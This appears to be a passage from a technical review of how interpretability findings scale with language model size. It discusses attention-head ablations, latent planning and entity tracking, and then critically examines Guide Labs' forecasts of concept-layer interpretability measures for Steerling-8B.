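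In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled selected heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Because heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other, Yin and Steinhardt left the top heads of one type intact when disabling the other. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads did, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

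A law for the number of heads would not show the takeover. Yin and Steinhardt defined each type as the top 2% of heads by score, so both groups grow in proportion to the total number of heads. A law for the *effect* of each group, such as the accuracy lost when the heads are disabled, could show it. This would require a separate curve for each mechanism, since a curve fitted only to induction heads in small models would poorly predict how large models learn from examples.

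The result depends on how one measures in-context learning. An older measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows with size. Many function vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, while the reverse never happened, so larger models might simply be further along in this change.

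### Planning one word ahead

Sometimes a mechanism is nearly absent in small models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to have the next word ready in order to choose "an" over "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it.

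The researchers looked inside the models for features that represented the coming word, such as "accountant", before the model produced the article. These features were rarely active in the smallest models. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many active when they chose the right article and far fewer when they chose the wrong one, and the largest had many either way. Switching the features off made models miss "an" more often. Making them five times stronger corrected many errors, even in the middle-sized models, which probably have an early form of the same mechanism. Neither intervention made much difference when the right answer was "a".

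A power law cannot describe a quantity that starts at zero, because zero has no logarithm. Fitting only the models in which the mechanism is active would give an exponent, but not the size at which the mechanism first appears. Counting correct answers would also be misleading, because all the models do well on sentences that need "a", and the small ones do so by always choosing the more common article. Performance on those sentences looks the same at every size, even though the mechanism for the other sentences develops as the models get larger.

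This kind of planning is limited. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, and models often chose a rhyme in advance. But even the larger ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to that rhyme.

### Differences that size does not explain

Small and large models can also differ for reasons other than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share some of their calculations in groups. It disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. Breaking the copying of repeated tokens required disabling 22 heads in Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28 in its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models of any size.

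The two families also differ in their training data, so the shared calculations may not be the whole explanation. The number of heads that must be disabled to break a task doesn't measure how many are needed to do it, since a model with many backup heads is hard to break even if its circuit is small.

The trend within a single model family depended on the test questions. When each Pythia model was tested on factual questions it knew, such as the capital of France, the number of attention heads needed to break it fell from 135 in the 160-million-parameter model to 4 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. On questions that all the Pythia models knew, the number fell only from 135 to 93. The scaling exponents between these two sizes are about −0.9 and −0.1, respectively.

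In the Qwen2.5 models, recall of facts seemed to change abruptly with size. Disabling all the heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by more than 90% in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. The paper calls this a phase transition. The larger models may instead need the first layer for almost everything, since the name task also depended on a head in that layer. Testing the models on unrelated tasks with that layer disabled would help to decide between these explanations. The paper also gives two figures, one and eight, for the number of heads that must be disabled to break the smallest model.

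Studies of small and large models can also differ in the task they use. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters what a box contained after objects had been put in, removed and moved. In earlier work, toy models combined such changes step by step through their layers. The pretrained models instead gathered the relevant objects in parallel at the end, once the question named a box. Tang and colleagues suspect that the task explains this difference. The text in their study names each object outright, so a model can look it up without tracking every change. To find out whether size also matters, researchers would have to give small and large models the same text.

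## Forecasting interpretability measures for a larger model

A line fitted to small models is most useful if it predicts a model outside the fit. Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with a built-in layer of named concepts, reports such a test in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026). It fitted curves to four interpretability measures in small models, extended them, and compared the predictions with Steerling-8B, its model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the full account.

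### A built-in layer of concepts

In an ordinary transformer, the final list of numbers for each token goes straight to the output head, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling first splits the list into three parts:

final list = known part + unknown part + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of 33,732 directions, one for each concept on a fixed list. An AI system labelled the training text with these concepts, passage by passage, and the model learns to detect them. The unknown part is a weighted sum of another 101,196 directions, which the model learns without labels. The residual is what remains after subtracting the other two. Because the output head is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

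Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The company also trained small next-token models with the same concept layer, but it reports no 8-billion-parameter version of them, so only the diffusion forecasts can be checked against a result at that size.

### The four measures

Concept loss measures how well the model detects the listed concepts in new text. The model gives each concept a probability at each token, but the labels apply to whole passages, so the researchers calculate the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. The loss is the average penalty for wrong probabilities over all the concepts, so zero is perfect. Nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage, so even a poor detector has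 a tiny loss. If passages had ten labels each (an invented figure), a model that gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0027.

Independence loss measures whether the known and unknown parts carry overlapping information. It is based on the squared covariances between numbers in one part and numbers in the other, so it is zero when the two parts have no linear relationship. It has no upper limit, and it depends on how large the numbers are. Doubling all the numbers in both parts multiplies the loss by 16, although the correlation between the parts stays the same.

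Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the known part adds 4 to the score, the unknown part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 1), or 0.875. Because the unknown part counts too, a high value doesn't mean that people can name most of the concepts involved.

Concept alignment measures how well a concept's direction matches its label. The researchers find the tokens whose scores each direction raises most, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the concept's name and description. For a concept about academic publishers, "Wiley" and "ISBN" would be good matches.

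Training directly reduces the first two measures. It raises contribution indirectly, because the unknown part learns to reproduce what the known part misses. Alignment is the only measure without its own training objective.

### Why the curves need a limit

The company fitted each measure m to training compute C with

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

where e is the limit that the measure approaches, and A and β are positive constants. The sign is plus for the two losses, which fall towards their limit, and minus for contribution and alignment, which rise towards theirs.

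A rising quantity with a maximum cannot follow a pure power law indefinitely. On the fitted curve, contribution rises from about 0.72 at the smallest compute budget to 0.82 at the largest. A power law through those two values would reach 1.02 at Steerling's compute, but a share cannot exceed 1. The same calculation for alignment gives 5.3 on a scale whose maximum is 5. As with a language model's loss, only the distance from the limit can follow a power law. If e is 1, the residual's share of the score falls as C^(−β) and never reaches zero.

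A quantity that falls with model size has the same problem if its lower limit is above zero. The practical difficulty is estimating the limit from models that are still far from it.

### Predicted and measured values

The first column of numbers below, calculated from the fitted exponents and limits, shows what one would have predicted for Steerling assuming no further change beyond the largest budget in the fit.

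| Measure | Curve at the largest fitted budget | Forecast for Steerling-8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | about 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 7.1 | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.82 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The company emphasizes that three of the four forecasts came close and that independence loss turned out better than predicted. Compared with assuming no change, however, the independence loss forecast added the most information, even though its error was the most conspicuous. It was 1.4 times too high, while assuming no change would have been 4.6 times too high. For contribution, the curve predicted nearly twice as much improvement as occurred, so the forecast missed by 0.039, while assuming no change would have missed by about 0.054.

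The forecast of concept loss looks almost exact partly because the values are so small. The paper reports an error of at most 0.0004, which could be a fifth of the measured value. The twofold test that pharmacologists use for clearance is far too easy here. All four forecasts would pass it, but so would any forecast of contribution between 0.44 and 1.

The forecast extrapolated to Steerling, which used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, 246 times the most used by any fitted model. The fitted models covered a 31-fold range, from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations. Drug scaling usually extrapolates by a smaller factor than the fitted data cover. The four-species example covered a 400-fold range of body weights and extended it sevenfold.

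However, Steerling was not much larger than the largest transformer in the company's scaling study, which had 5.7 billion parameters before the concept layer was added. At the study's largest compute budget, a model of that size could train on only about 8 billion tokens, whereas Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion. The forecast therefore mainly tests the effect of much more training data, and is a weaker test of the effect of a much larger network.

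### Separating size from data

The first formula gives the same prediction to every model trained with the same compute, whether it is a small model with many tokens or a large one with few. The company had trained four to six sizes at each of four budgets, so it could also fit

m(P, D) = e ± (A₁ × P^(−α) + A₂ × D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Across both families, R² rose from between 0.49 and 0.75 to between 0.62 and 0.94. The results for the diffusion models were:

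| Measure | R², compute only | R², size and data | Forecast from size and data | Measured | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 | size |
| Independence loss | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.55 | size |
| Concept contribution | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 | both |
| Concept alignment | 0.64 | 0.93 | 3.97 | 3.77 | data |

At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trained on fewer tokens detects the concepts better and separates the known and unknown parts more cleanly, but a smaller model trained on more tokens has better alignment. No single split between model size and training tokens is best for all four measures, and a fit to compute alone would not show this.

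The better fit did not give better forecasts overall. The error for contribution shrank slightly, but the error for alignment nearly doubled. For independence loss, the first forecast was too high by a factor of 1.4, and the new one was too low by a factor of 2.5. Independence loss had the highest R² of the four measures in both fits, so R² was a poor guide to forecast accuracy here, as it is in drug scaling.

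The forecast was probably too low partly because the second fit estimated the limit of independence loss as zero, with a 90% interval from 0 to 1.9. In that fit, the data term shrinks about 20-fold when the number of tokens rises 100-fold, so with a limit of zero the forecast becomes small. The measured value, 1.55, lies within the interval for the limit itself.

The small models don't determine the other limits well either. The limits of contribution and alignment are 1.00 and 3.92 in the fit to compute, but 0.86 and 5.00 in the fit to size and data. Steerling's measured contribution is slightly above 0.86, the maximum under the second fit. According to the paper, several limits are at the ends of their scales, and these should be treated as bounds on the plateau instead of precise estimates.

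### The same problem in the validation loss

For validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts masked tokens in text held back from training, the paper compares a curve that has a limit with a straight line on logarithmic axes:

| | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | 2.25 | −0.47 |
| Curved forecast | 2.61 | −0.11 |
| Measured | 2.72 | |

Both forecasts of the loss were too low, but the curved one's error was about a quarter of the other's (0.11 versus 0.47). Because the loss is a logarithm, these errors mean that the probability Steerling gave the correct tokens, on a geometric average, was about 10% lower than the curved forecast and 37% lower than the other.

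The concept layer helps to explain why the straight line failed. Its list has the same length in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models can't use such a large list well, which raises their loss. As models grow, this effect shrinks and the loss falls quickly, but this source of improvement eventually runs out. A straight line wrongly extends the early, steep improvement to larger models. Pearce and Song found a similar distortion from embedding parameters in small language models.

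### A changing target

Forecasting a model assumes that its developers build it in the same way as the small ones. Guide Labs changed the recipe several times. The small models trained on web text written by people, while Steerling's data also included synthetic text, scientific papers and code. Late in Steerling's main training run, independence loss rose sharply, and the company responded with an extra 150 billion tokens of training under different settings. One change was a second penalty on overlap between the parts. The measurements depend on when one takes them:

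| | Independence loss | Contribution | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from compute | 2.16 | 0.915 | 3.87 |
| After the main training run | 1.91 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| After the extra training | 1.55 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| After training to follow instructions | 2.86 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

The paper compares its forecasts with the third row. Independence loss was "better than predicted" there, but the company had just changed the training to improve that loss. One stage later, it was a third worse than predicted. The small models' values were also unstable. The last phase of their training cut independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10. In that phase, the learning rate falls to zero and the model stops receiving correct concept labels in place of its own guesses.

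Design choices affect the other measures too. In a trial with smaller models, letting the correct labels fade out early in the main training run lowered alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6, a drop 11 times as large as the forecast's error.

The forecast was not made in advance, either. Guide Labs announced the model's release in *Steerling-8B* in February 2026, and the forecasts appeared in August. The researchers left Steerling out of the fits, but they could already have known its results when they chose the formulas and measures. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo had used partly different measures for the same design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025). Across three model sizes, they found that independence improved with size but concept detection stayed flat. They scored detection by how reliably the model ranked passages containing a concept above passages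 without it. Concept loss can improve without changing that ranking if the probabilities become more accurate.

The paper predicts that a next-token model with the same concept layer and compute as Steerling would have a contribution of 0.915, an alignment of 4.20 and an independence loss of 1.55. Nobody has checked these forecasts. Training such a model with the small models' recipe would be a fairer test.

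### What the built-in concepts leave open

It is not very surprising that larger models do better on a quantity they are trained to improve. For this reason, alignment is the most interesting of the four measures, but it still depends on a concept layer that ordinary models lack.

Keeping the list fixed may also make the benefit of size look larger. The smallest transformer in the study is 320 numbers wide, so it has about 105 named concepts per dimension. Steerling is 4,096 numbers wide and has about eight per dimension. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room. If so, a developer who lengthened the list as the model grew might see much less improvement. The company hopes to expand its list to millions of concepts, which would test this directly.

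Good scores on the four measures also did not guarantee control over the model. After the main training run, contribution was 0.851 and alignment 3.73, yet adding a concept's direction to the model's activations often failed to make the model write about that concept. About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers added them. Further training aimed at this problem improved the results.

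Other designs could follow different scaling laws. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built models that pass their activations through a wide, sparse set of features at every layer, with no list of named concepts. They estimate that such a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs 8 to 14 times as much training as an ordinary transformer to reach the same level of ability. They trained only two sizes, about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is too few to test a scaling law.

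### Forecasts for ordinary models

No one appears to have published a forecast of an interpretability measure for an ordinary language model of an unseen size. The exponents for Rosetta neurons, for example, describe only the models used in the fit. The closest counterpart, *The Geometric Wall*, makes predictions for unseen layers instead. It uses 844 sparse autoencoders from every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, it estimates how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, then relates this rate to the shape of the layer's activations, including how many directions they vary in locally and how strongly they curve. In both models, these properties predicted the rate in layers left out of the fit, while depth alone did not reliably predict it.

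The paper reports a separate fit of the relationship for each model, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model could have been used to predict the larger one. Autoencoders for testing this already exist. One could fit the relationship in the 2-billion-parameter model, measure the shape of the activations in the larger model, and predict how quickly its reconstruction error falls. However, most layers have autoencoders in only the two sizes common to all layers, which is too few to estimate a limit.

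Forecasts of performance are more developed than forecasts of interpretability measures. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the largest compute budget used in the fit. All five losses came within 1% of the forecast. Steerling's loss was 4% above its curved forecast, but that forecast extrapolated further and the training recipe changed. The particle study also had far more data to fit, with 136 combinations of model size and compute across ten compute budgets.

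Benchmark accuracy is more like contribution, because it cannot exceed 100%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy for language models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used in the fit, with an average error below three percentage points. The fit left out models that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because their results were too noisy.

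These successes don't mean that small models are generally enough. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and estimates from small models unreliable. These findings concern the loss, which researchers can measure far more consistently than any of the interpretability measures here.
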